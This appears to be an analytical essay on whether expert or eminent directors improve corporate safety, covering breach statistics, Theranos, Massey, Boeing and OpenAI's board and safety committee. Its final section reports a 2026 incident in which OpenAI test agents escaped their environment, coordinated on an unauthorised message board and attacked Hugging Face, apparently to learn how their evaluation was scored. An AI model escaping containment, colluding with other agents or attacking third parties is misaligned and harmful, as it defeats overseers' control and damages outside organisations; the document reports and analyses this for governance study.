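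### Too few experts to count

The result of a statistical study of directors and breaches can depend on a handful of cases, even when the study covers thousands of companies. Only 1 or 2 per cent of listed companies report a breach in a typical year, and few boards have the committee or expert being studied.

*Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) shows how fragile such results can be. Its introduction describes 265 companies with breaches matched with 265 without, but its tables cover 127 breaches in 9,633 firm-years. Companies with a technology committee had nearly three times the odds of reporting a breach, after adjusting for size and other characteristics, while companies whose finance chief had IT expertise had less than half the odds.

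The paper's averages imply that only about five of the 127 breaches happened at companies with a technology committee, and about four at companies with an expert finance chief. A few more or fewer breaches in either group could have changed the results considerably. The study also used the same public list of breaches as Higgs and colleagues, and Robert Pinsker worked on both studies, so the second result on committees does not independently confirm the first.

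Haislip and colleagues attributed the extra breaches at companies with committees to better detection, and the smaller number at companies with expert finance chiefs to better prevention. Both explanations may be true, but if more breaches and fewer breaches are each taken as evidence that expertise helps, breach counts cannot be used to show that it doesn't. The researchers did acknowledge that companies with committees might really have suffered more breaches.

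They also found more reported breaches at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, their later article, extended the data to 2017 and instead found fewer reported breaches at companies with such chief executives.

*The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) suggests that the benefit depends on a company's size. The study covered Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018 and looked at whether their boards shared directors with technology firms. These ties reduced the likelihood of a breach more at larger companies than at smaller ones, perhaps because larger companies have the staff and money to act on good advice. The reduction was also greater when the chief executive had worked in IT. But such a tie doesn't show that a director understands security, since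 a banker who sits on a software company's board would also create one.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* makes the strongest claims for expert directors. The manuscript is undated but cites research from 2025, and it omits its authors' names, as papers submitted for review often do. It examines 428 attacks on American listed companies between 2010 and 2021, and counts any director with an IT-related degree as an expert.

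Companies with more of these directors reported fewer attacks of three kinds:

- phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing sensitive information
- misconfiguration, in which they exploit incorrect security settings
- unauthorised access, for example with stolen passwords

Companies with IT directors did not report significantly fewer malware attacks or attacks overall. The researchers argue that these directors mainly make a company's staff more alert. To support this, they point out that companies with IT directors used more security-related words in their annual reports. That is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, since banks wrote much more about risk after the financial crisis whether or not the law required them to create a risk committee.

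The findings on attacks are weaker than they look, because hardly any companies had an IT director. These directors filled about 0.1 per cent of board seats, so if boards have about ten members, roughly 220 of the 22,106 firm-years included one. About 0.3 per cent of all firm-years had a phishing attack, so we would expect fewer than one among those 220 even if the directors had no effect. The expected numbers for misconfiguration and unauthorised access are also below one.

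The manuscript's simplest estimates are about the size they would be if companies with IT directors had suffered none of these three kinds of attack. By a rough calculation, these companies would have had no such attacks about one time in seven by luck, even if IT directors made no difference. The manuscript reports much stronger statistical significance, but standard tests can overstate certainty when the group is this small and the attacks are this rare.

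The manuscript also describes attacks on companies with IT directors as milder, because these companies lost fewer records. But the researchers counted companies that weren't attacked as losing zero records, so the lower figure may partly reflect fewer attacks. The total financial cost of attacks was not significantly lower.

The results barely changed when the researchers dealt with selection by adjusting for how likely each company was to have an IT director, much as Khedar and colleagues did with honoured directors. This required an "instrument", something that affects breaches only by making a company more likely to appoint an IT director. They used the number of IT directors serving on boards in the company's home state, combined with whether that state had a law requiring companies to disclose breaches.

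The instrument is doubtful, however. A law that requires companies to disclose breaches can raise the number they report, regardless of who sits on the board. Nearly every state also had such a law by 2010, when the data begin, so the laws provide few useful comparisons. The remaining variation is mostly between states with many IT directors and states with few, and those states differ in other ways that could affect hacking.

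The researchers also found that companies tended to add IT directors in the three years after an attack, and that companies that did so had fewer attacks later. They interpret this as learning from experience and may be right, but the imaginary firms with useless experts also had fewer breaches after appointing them. The researchers allowed for the number of earlier attacks, which helps, but they still can't tell what would have happened without the new directors.

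None of these measures quite captures the expertise the interviewees had in mind. An expert director told Lowry and colleagues that "cyber is its own discipline", so a computing degree or a seat on a technology committee may be weak evidence that a director can question a CISO. AI labs could have a similar problem, since a director who knows how to build a model may not know how to test whether it is dangerous.

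### The disclosure that regulators dropped

In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, proposed a rule that would have given outsiders better information by making companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise. According to JD Supra, a company with such a director would have had to name the director and describe the expertise in full. The rule would not have required companies to appoint a director with that expertise.

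Lowry and colleagues report that comments against the idea outnumbered those in favour by nearly two to one. The SEC dropped it from the final rule, which it adopted in July 2023 by three votes to two (Carlson and Isles, *SEC Publishes Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosure Final Rule*, 2023). Inside Cybersecurity reported that the NACD welcomed the decision and called rules affecting the make-up of boards in this area "regulatory overreach".

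The SEC accepted that managers do most of the work of designing and running a company's defences, and wrote that directors with broad skills "often effectively oversee management's efforts without specific subject matter expertise" (quoted in IR Magazine's *SEC adopts cyber security rules without director expertise element*). The directors without expertise told Lowry and her co-authors much the same, but most of the security specialists said the opposite. Neither the interviews nor the statistics available at the time could prove the SEC wrong. Requiring companies to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise might also have encouraged them to recruit someone with a respectable certificate just so they could name an expert.

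The final rule does require companies to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what role management plays. A company can satisfy this by describing its committees and the reports they receive, which boards have whether or not they include an expert. Naming an expert remains voluntary. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC declines to require identification of cybersecurity expertise on board* found that only a third of the top 25 companies highlighted cybersecurity expertise in a director's biography, and only a handful of those explained how the director had acquired it.

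## Why have boards of eminent people failed to prevent disasters?

After a disaster, courts and investigators can make a company hand over its board minutes and can question its directors under oath. We therefore know much more about what directors knew and did at Theranos, Massey Energy and Boeing than we could learn from counting breaches or bad loans.

A director can prevent a disaster only if she has the expertise to recognise the danger and the information that would reveal it, the board has the power to make management change course, and enough directors are willing to use that power. An eminent appointee may bring one of these to a board that lacks the others.

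### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its portable analyser could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*, the machine could complete only a small number of them. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that in 2014 Holmes told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue, but that the company recorded little more than $100,000. Patients were also at risk, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines.

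George Shultz, a former secretary of state, met Holmes in 2011 for a planned ten minutes, talked with her for two and a half hours, and joined the Theranos board that month. By 2014, according to Fortune (2014), he had introduced nearly all the other outside directors to the company. They included Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry, two former senators, a retired admiral and James Mattis, a retired Marine general. Most of these directors had come through one enthusiastic friend, so an investor would have been mistaken to count each famous name as a separate judgement that Theranos was sound.

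Only two of the ten outside directors in 2015 were physicians. William Foege was an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control, and Bill Frist had been a transplant surgeon before he entered the Senate. Neither had made his career in laboratory testing, and a specialist in that field might have seen through the company's claims.

The directors also had little power. Business Insider noted that Holmes chaired the board and that her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sat on it. Holmes held a majority of the shareholder votes until she settled with the SEC in 2018, so she could have replaced the directors if they had dismissed her. They could still have resigned and explained why, which would have badly damaged a company that depended on their reputations.

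Holmes controlled most of what the board heard. Mattis testified at her trial in 2021 that he had thought Theranos ran its tests on its own machines, when it ran most of them on other companies' equipment. But in 2014 one director, Shultz, heard from his grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, that the company was misusing its quality-control data. Shultz believed Holmes instead. He couldn't easily judge a dispute about laboratory statistics, and by Holmes's account he had seen her at least once a week since they met.

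An earlier and less famous board had come closer to removing Holmes. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed Theranos, recounts that the directors decided in 2008 to replace her as chief executive after learning that her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. She talked them out of it in one meeting.

Carreyrou's first article on the company's technology appeared in October 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that by the end of that month, the board had shrunk to Holmes, Balwani, Mattis, a construction executive and the company's outside lawyer. Foege and Frist had moved to an advisory board, so the medical company had no physician on its board of directors. The remaining directors said they stood "wholeheartedly behind" management.

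### Massey Energy

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey's lead independent director was Admiral Bobby Inman, who was teaching a university course called Managing Crises at the time and, according to The Texas Tribune (2010), had directed the NSA, served as deputy director of the CIA and chaired the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

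Inman joined the board in 1985, as Schmidt notes in *Blankenship stepping down as Massey CEO*. That was 15 years before Don Blankenship became chief executive, so Inman would not count as a co-opted director in the study by Coles and colleagues. The board also had relevant expertise. Another director, Stanley Suboleski, was a mining engineer who had served on the federal commission that hears mine safety disputes.

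Massey Energy's directors needed no secret information to see that something was wrong. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) found that safety citations at the company's mines rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when they reached 10,653. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two miners. In 2009 federal inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders for serious repeated violations at its Upper Big Branch mine, nearly 19 times the national rate.

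J. Davitt McAteer, who led an inquiry for the state's governor, reported in *Upper Big Branch* (May 2011) that three basic safety systems had failed: the ventilation did not clear methane from the mine, there was too little crushed limestone to stop coal dust from igniting, and the water sprays that should have put out small fires were broken. Miners had raised the ventilation problem with senior managers and were told, "Don't worry about it."

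Massey already had a board committee for safety. Shareholders sued the directors in 2007 for neglecting safety and environmental law, and the 2008 settlement required a committee that would report to the full board every quarter. Motley Rice, the shareholders' law firm, announced "significant structural changes".

Documents that became public in 2011 show how little the committee did with its mandate. The new vice-president for safety was supposed to report to it but reported to Blankenship, according to WYSO (2011). The committee also started collecting information from the company's safety compliance system only after the explosion. The settlement had also required a public report on worker safety, but shareholders later complained that the company's social responsibility report for 2008 had left it out, according to the West Virginia Record.

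A lack of information was therefore part of the problem, but the board could have asked for the citations if it had wanted to know about safety. Strine found that management, with the board's knowledge, fought the regulators and treated frequent accusations of violations as normal. Inman agreed with Blankenship that the federal mine safety agency favoured unions and was singling out Massey's non-union mines. Someone who believes that can take ten thousand citations as evidence of the agency's bias.

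Inman's experience may even have made him slower to act. He believed that an organisation should usually keep its leader immediately after a crisis, a view that Strine connected with Inman's career in the navy and the CIA. Seventeen days after the explosion, Inman said in a statement from Massey Energy that Blankenship had the board's "full support and confidence". In May he announced that a committee created in 2009 to handle shareholders' inquiries would examine the company's safety record, according to *Admiral Inman, Massey Energy's Lead Independent Director, Letter to William Patterson*.

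By autumn Inman had changed his mind. He spoke privately with a company that wanted to buy Massey, and the independent directors set up a committee without Blankenship to consider a sale. Blankenship left in December. The board had kept him in charge through years of rising citations and pushed him out only when his reputation was hurting the company's prospects.

Strine's findings were preliminary, and the oversight claims never went to trial. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017) dismissed them because the shareholders had lost the right to sue when another company bought Massey. The judge had found the oversight claim "viable", according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2017).

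### The duty to hear about the main danger

Delaware's duty of oversight dates from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders rarely won such cases, and the best-known exception involved the ice cream maker Blue Bell.

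Three people died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell Creameries products that contained listeria, a dangerous bacterium. A shareholder obtained the company's board minutes and sued. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in the case, summarizes the complaint, which alleged that inspectors had been finding dirty conditions in Blue Bell's plants since 2009 and that the company received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. According to the complaint, the board's minutes for 2014 recorded no discussion of those tests, although the directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

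Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems to the directors. A lower court had dismissed the claim, partly because executives regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine replied that executives at any company will mention operations at every board meeting, so such briefings could not be enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, and the board had to try to set up a system for hearing about it. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

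This standard is low enough that symbolic oversight might well satisfy it. The court asked whether the board had tried to create a system, and explicitly did not examine how well a system worked. Strine cited an earlier case in which General Motors shareholders lost, although customers had died, because the company had a way of reporting risk to the board. The duty also does not require any director to understand the reports.

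The duty is still useful to outsiders because shareholders can ask for minutes and board papers, which can reveal that a board never discussed its company's main danger. A director who knows this has a reason to put safety on the agenda, even if she doesn't know what to ask about it.

A Delaware court could plausibly consider the safety of AI models mission critical at OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides those models. But Strine wrote about "central compliance risks", and an AI lab could take an enormous risk without breaking any safety rule. Delaware judges have been more reluctant to blame directors for business risks that were legal. Citigroup's directors, for example, escaped liability for billions of dollars of losses on subprime mortgages.

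The Blue Bell case also shows how a chief executive can weaken a board that has the legal power to act. In 2016 the directors voted to make someone other than Paul Kruse, the chief executive, chair of the board. Kruse threatened to resign, and they voted again and gave him back the post. (OpenAI's board faced a much larger revolt when it removed its chief executive in 2023.)

### Boeing before and after 2019

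Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about the software before the first crash.

Some of Boeing's directors at the time brought mainly prestige, such as Caroline Kennedy, a former ambassador, and Kenneth Duberstein, once Ronald Reagan's chief of staff. Others had run operations where safety is critical. Lawrence Kellner had led Continental Airlines, David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and Lynn Good headed Duke Energy, which operates nuclear power stations. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, had commanded a nuclear submarine. These directors knew enough to ask how Boeing made sure its aircraft were safe, even if they were not all experts in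 flight-control software.

The shareholders argued that the board had no regular way of finding out about safety problems. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn relied heavily on *Marchand* when she let their case, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, proceed in September 2021. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors did not regularly discuss it. Managers decided what to report to the board, and most of what they reported concerned production and sales.

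Zurn also found the claim adequate on the second part of the duty, which is not to ignore warnings. The complaint alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem, accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe, and put off their own investigation until regulators had finished theirs. The second crash happened before the regulators finished. Boeing's insurers, rather than the directors, paid the $237.5 million settlement.

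In August 2019 Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, chaired by Giambastiani. He had been a director since 2009 and knew no more than before, but he now had a specific responsibility, and the head of a new safety organisation reported to his committee. Massey's safety chief had not reported directly to the directors. John Richardson, another retired admiral, who had run the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, joined Boeing's board that October.

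On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow a repair, and that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing had no record of the removal. The agency blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

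Boeing's production problems were not new, and a board committee can ask how often work goes unrecorded even if it cannot read the missing records. Seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also doubted that employees could report problems without fear of retaliation. Better reporting from executives to directors does little good if employees are afraid to tell executives about problems.

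The door plug accident shows that a company can have a safety committee, experienced directors and a direct line from its head of safety, and still deliver an aircraft without the bolts. The committee may have caught other faults that the public never heard about, and we cannot tell from one accident whether Boeing's overall risk rose or fell.

| Board | Knowledge | Information | Power | Willingness |
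|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Two physicians, neither a laboratory specialist | Holmes controlled most of it | Holmes held most of the votes | Shultz rejected his grandson's warning |
| Massey before the explosion | Some mining expertise | Citations were public, but the safety committee did not collect internal reports | Enough to remove the chief executive | Missing |
| Boeing before the second crash | Experience of airlines, engines and nuclear power | No regular safety reports | Enough to remove the chief executive | Weak after the first crash |
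| Boeing in January 2024 | More safety experience | A dedicated committee, but poor records and fearful employees | Enough to remove the chief executive | Unclear |

### How much can one expert add?

Adding knowledge alone may still leave a board unable to stop most dangers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a board has a 40 per cent chance of understanding a particular danger, a 50 per cent chance of hearing about it, a 90 per cent chance of having the power to act and a 50 per cent chance of being willing to. If these chances are independent, the board has a 9 per cent chance of stopping the danger (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5). Adding an expert who raises the chance of understanding to 90 per cent raises the chance of stopping the danger to only about 20 per cent.

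An expert would probably do more than that, because the four chances are not independent. The cybersecurity expert in the previous section added to the board's knowledge and also improved its information by getting it to commission an outside review. If the expert in this example also raises the chance that the board hears about the danger to 80 per cent, the board stops it about 32 per cent of the time. But expertise can make a director less willing to act if she shares the industry's contempt for its regulator, as Inman came to share Blankenship's.

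### The boards nobody investigates

We cannot tell from these three cases whether eminent boards fail more often than others, because we picked only boards that had failed. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 large companies have eminent directors, and that such directors cut the chance of a disaster over a decade from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. We would expect nine disasters at the companies with eminent directors and eight at those without. Someone who studied only the disasters would find eminent directors at most of them and might wrongly conclude that such directors were useless or harmful.

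Fame makes the problem worse. People remember Theranos partly because Kissinger was on its board, while few could name the directors of an obscure laboratory that misled its patients. Investigators also look for missed warnings only after something has gone wrong. Many companies that never had an accident probably have equally embarrassing minutes. (This is less of a concern at Massey, because inspectors recorded its violations before the explosion and could compare them with those of other mines.)

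Failures can refute the claim that a distinguished board is enough to keep a company safe. They can also show how oversight broke down, which a statistical study usually cannot. To estimate how much directors help, researchers also need to study companies where things went well.

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of nonprofit American hospitals for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), and compared hospitals that gave good care with hospitals that gave poor care. Boards at the better hospitals were more likely to make quality of care a priority and to have a committee for it. This is encouraging, particularly because bad care harms patients rather than shareholders. But well-run hospitals may attract more attentive directors, so the survey can't show that the boards improved care.

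Expert directors who demonstrably prevented an accident are much harder to find, partly because accidents that do not happen rarely lead to inquiries. The nuclear industry offers a close example, although its experts were outside the boardroom. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced inspectors to every nuclear plant and reports its findings to the company that runs the plant.

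In March 1987 federal regulators shut down Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. As Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations then told the utility that the problem lay with its corporate management, and pressed its directors to act. The president resigned and the chief executive retired early in 1988. The regulators let the plant restart in 1989 under new leadership.

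The inspectors supplied knowledge and information that the directors lacked, and the directors used their power to change the management. But it is hard to say how much credit the board deserves, because INPO had been criticising the plant's operation for years and the directors acted only when the reactors were shut down and the company was paying for replacement electricity.

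## What have safety and security directors changed at OpenAI?

OpenAI's board has left a fuller public record than any other frontier lab's, because its directors dismissed a famous chief executive and some later explained why in interviews and under oath. The company has also had directors who specialised in AI policy, cybersecurity and AI safety, so we can look at what happened after each joined or left.

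### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

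Keach Hagey describes two such episodes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

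Toner's request is one of the few publicly known cases of an OpenAI director checking what management said about safety. As an expert, she knew what paperwork should exist, so she got a true answer that a more trusting director would have missed. But learning the truth does not by itself change the company's behaviour, and the India test shows how much the board still depended on luck.

In October 2023 CSET published the report, co-written by Toner, that contrasted the launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. *The New York Times* reported that Altman wrote to colleagues that the report was dangerous to OpenAI, partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Altman's complaint had some merit, since few boards would be happy to see a director praise a competitor in print. Toner says he then lied to other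 directors to get her off the board. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go, which McCauley had never said. A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove Toner but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

Sutskever had meanwhile compiled a 52-page memo on what he considered Altman's dishonesty and sent it to the three outsiders. On 17 November the four voted to remove Altman. They gave the public almost no reasons and warned Microsoft, the company's largest investor, only minutes beforehand. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave. Only D'Angelo among the four kept his seat when Altman returned.

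The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the report itself. According to the summary, the old board acted within its authority but hastily, without giving Altman a chance to respond, and his conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement, wrote in *The Economist* that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims and had found Altman forthcoming.

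The lawyers found that lost trust, not a concern about safety, led to the dismissal. Toner's account conflicts with that finding less than it seems to. A director who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells her about safety checks can lose trust in him without believing that any particular product is dangerous. If that happened here, the dispute was about whether the board could do its job, which matters for safety even if no unsafe release caused the dispute.

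The dismissal probably weakened oversight at first. For about nine months OpenAI had no outside director whose main work was AI safety or AI policy. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

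OpenAI did formally strengthen its board in December 2023, when it published rules for handling catastrophic risks that gave the board an explicit right to reverse executives' decisions. But later directors knew that most of those who had voted to fire Sam Altman the month before had lost their seats. Two of the ousted directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, concluded in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

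### A general, a professor and a committee

OpenAI announced its first Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike resigned. Altman helped lead the committee, alongside D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. The committee could only make recommendations.

Paul Nakasone joined the board and the committee in June, four months after stepping down as director of the NSA, according to Peters in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*. OpenAI wanted him to help protect its systems against increasingly capable attackers. *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had already broken into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that executives had told employees and the board but not the public. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in April 2024. He says a major reason was a memo in which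 he warned directors that the company could not keep out foreign spies. OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising concerns.

Most of the criticism of Nakasone concerned surveillance. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed its mass data collection, called the appointment a betrayal of "the rights of every person on Earth". Earlier that year, Senator Ron Wyden had revealed that the NSA under Nakasone bought records of Americans' internet use without a warrant. People who feared that OpenAI would share users' conversations with the government had reason to dislike the appointment, even if it improved the company's security.

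OpenAI's defences did get stronger. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had limited how many employees knew about sensitive projects, isolated some of its systems from outside networks and installed fingerprint scanners. These are measures one would hope for from a former NSA director such as Nakasone. But the newspaper linked them to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which released a strong model in January 2025 that OpenAI suspected was copied from its own. OpenAI had also hired a new chief information security officer. Nakasone may have pressed for all these changes, or he may only have approved of them.

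Zico Kolter joined the board in August 2024. The following month, after a 90-day review, OpenAI took Altman off the Safety and Security Committee, made Kolter its chair and gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members. No law required these changes, and they improved the committee's formal independence.

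The time OpenAI spends testing its models is one kind of risk behaviour that outsiders can sometimes observe, and it seems to have worsened. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had just days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is plausible for some tests. The committee might also have prevented a steeper decline. Still, the company does not appear to have slowed down in the first eight months after Kolter arrived.

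The best-known delay came in July 2025, when Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying OpenAI needed more safety tests. The model came out in August. Altman presented the delay as the company's decision and did not mention the committee, so although OpenAI sometimes waits, this case is not evidence that a director required it to.

### What the committee can do

The committee got its firmest powers from regulators. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring in October 2025, because they oversee charities there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware set out their conditions. Not for Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions.

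The condition that the coalition considers most important requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits everyone. Bank directors with financial expertise seem to have supported risks that suited shareholders, and this condition removes the legal excuse for doing the same at OpenAI. Directors could still persuade themselves that the mission requires winning the AI race.

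The committee's position under these agreements, and under OpenAI's own rules, is as follows.

| Question | Position |
|---|---|
| What can the SSC review? | Safety and security practices across OpenAI, during development as well as at release |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes. It can also require fixes first, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds |
| Who sits on it? | Directors of the Foundation. The chair cannot be a director of the company |
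| What information does it get? | Executives brief it on safety tests before major releases, and the chair can attend the company's board meetings as an observer |
| What staff does it have? | The Foundation must give it adequate staff and resources, but critics doubt that it has |
| Can it dismiss the chief executive? | No. That power belongs to the company's board, which the Foundation's board appoints |
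| Has it delayed or stopped a release? | No case is publicly known |

The directors can stop a model that passes the company's thresholds, which lets them act on their own judgement. An outside expert told Route Fifty, in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. He also thought that a lot depended on how far the boards of the Foundation and the company would overlap. By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors were also on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring.

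The critics also point to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. D'Angelo was one of the four members of the committee that regulators were relying on. His stake in a supplier means he gains from OpenAI's growth, though it does not give him a direct reason to approve an unsafe model.

Staffing may be a bigger weakness. A thorough review of one frontier model would mean reading hundreds of pages of test results and working out what the testers had failed to try. Kolter can do this, but he also heads a university department. If executives choose what goes into the briefing, the committee has the same problem as the boards that let their security chiefs tell them what to ask.

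The Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Companies have good reason to keep such discussions private, since executives may be less frank if they expect their remarks to become public. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the committee works.

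Even a confirmed record of no blocked releases would be ambiguous. Suppose a demanding committee has reviewed 20 major OpenAI releases. If OpenAI were careful enough that the committee would block only 1 in 20, there would be a 36 per cent chance that the committee had blocked none. If OpenAI were careless enough that the committee would block half, the chance would be about one in a million. A clean record would then be excellent evidence that OpenAI is careful, but only if the committee is demanding, because a lenient one would block nothing at a careless company either.

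### The incidents of July 2026

The incidents that tested this system in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of unreleased models, not during a release. Some of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

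OpenAI published its own findings the same month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with plans to improve security and monitoring. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's technical report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. A director who read only management's account would have missed some of the most alarming evidence.

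OpenAI's later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, states that an internal research model was the main cause. The committee's best-known power, its veto over releases, was therefore of little use, because a veto does nothing about a model that becomes dangerous during testing, months before anyone asks to release it. The committee also had the right to review how OpenAI develops models. It could have used that right to ask whether the test environments were secure and who was watching the agents, but it is not public whether it did.

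Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, and the employees said that no new precautions followed. If the report is accurate, the executives who briefed the directors already had, in writing, the information a safety committee most needed.

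Safety leadership below the board was also changing. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported on 9 July that one of the top safety and policy executives was about to leave. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, shortly before the attack. It was the fourth safety-focused team that OpenAI had dissolved in about two years, and three of the four were dissolved after the committee was formed. A board that was protecting safety staff would have had several occasions to object, although companies reorganise for many reasons and the work may continue under another name.

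The committee's response to the incidents is mostly unknown. Kolter had not commented on them publicly by 9 September, according to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article republished by Ammon News. The article describes the committee as having the final say on new models such as Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. The committee evidently let Astra go ahead within weeks of the most serious loss of control the company had disclosed. It may have insisted on extra safeguards first, but outsiders can't tell.

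California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

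OpenAI replied that the case concerns a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The reply has some merit, since Anthropic's agents had also broken out of internal environments and hacked into companies, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). As with reported breaches, a high count of such incidents may also partly reflect closer monitoring. But OpenAI could still be at fault even if every lab has the same problem, though no court has yet tested the state's allegations.

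The lawsuit names both the company and the Foundation, the nonprofit whose directors oversee safety, as defendants. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who filed it, had accepted the restructuring a year earlier, partly because of the committee's powers. He now alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

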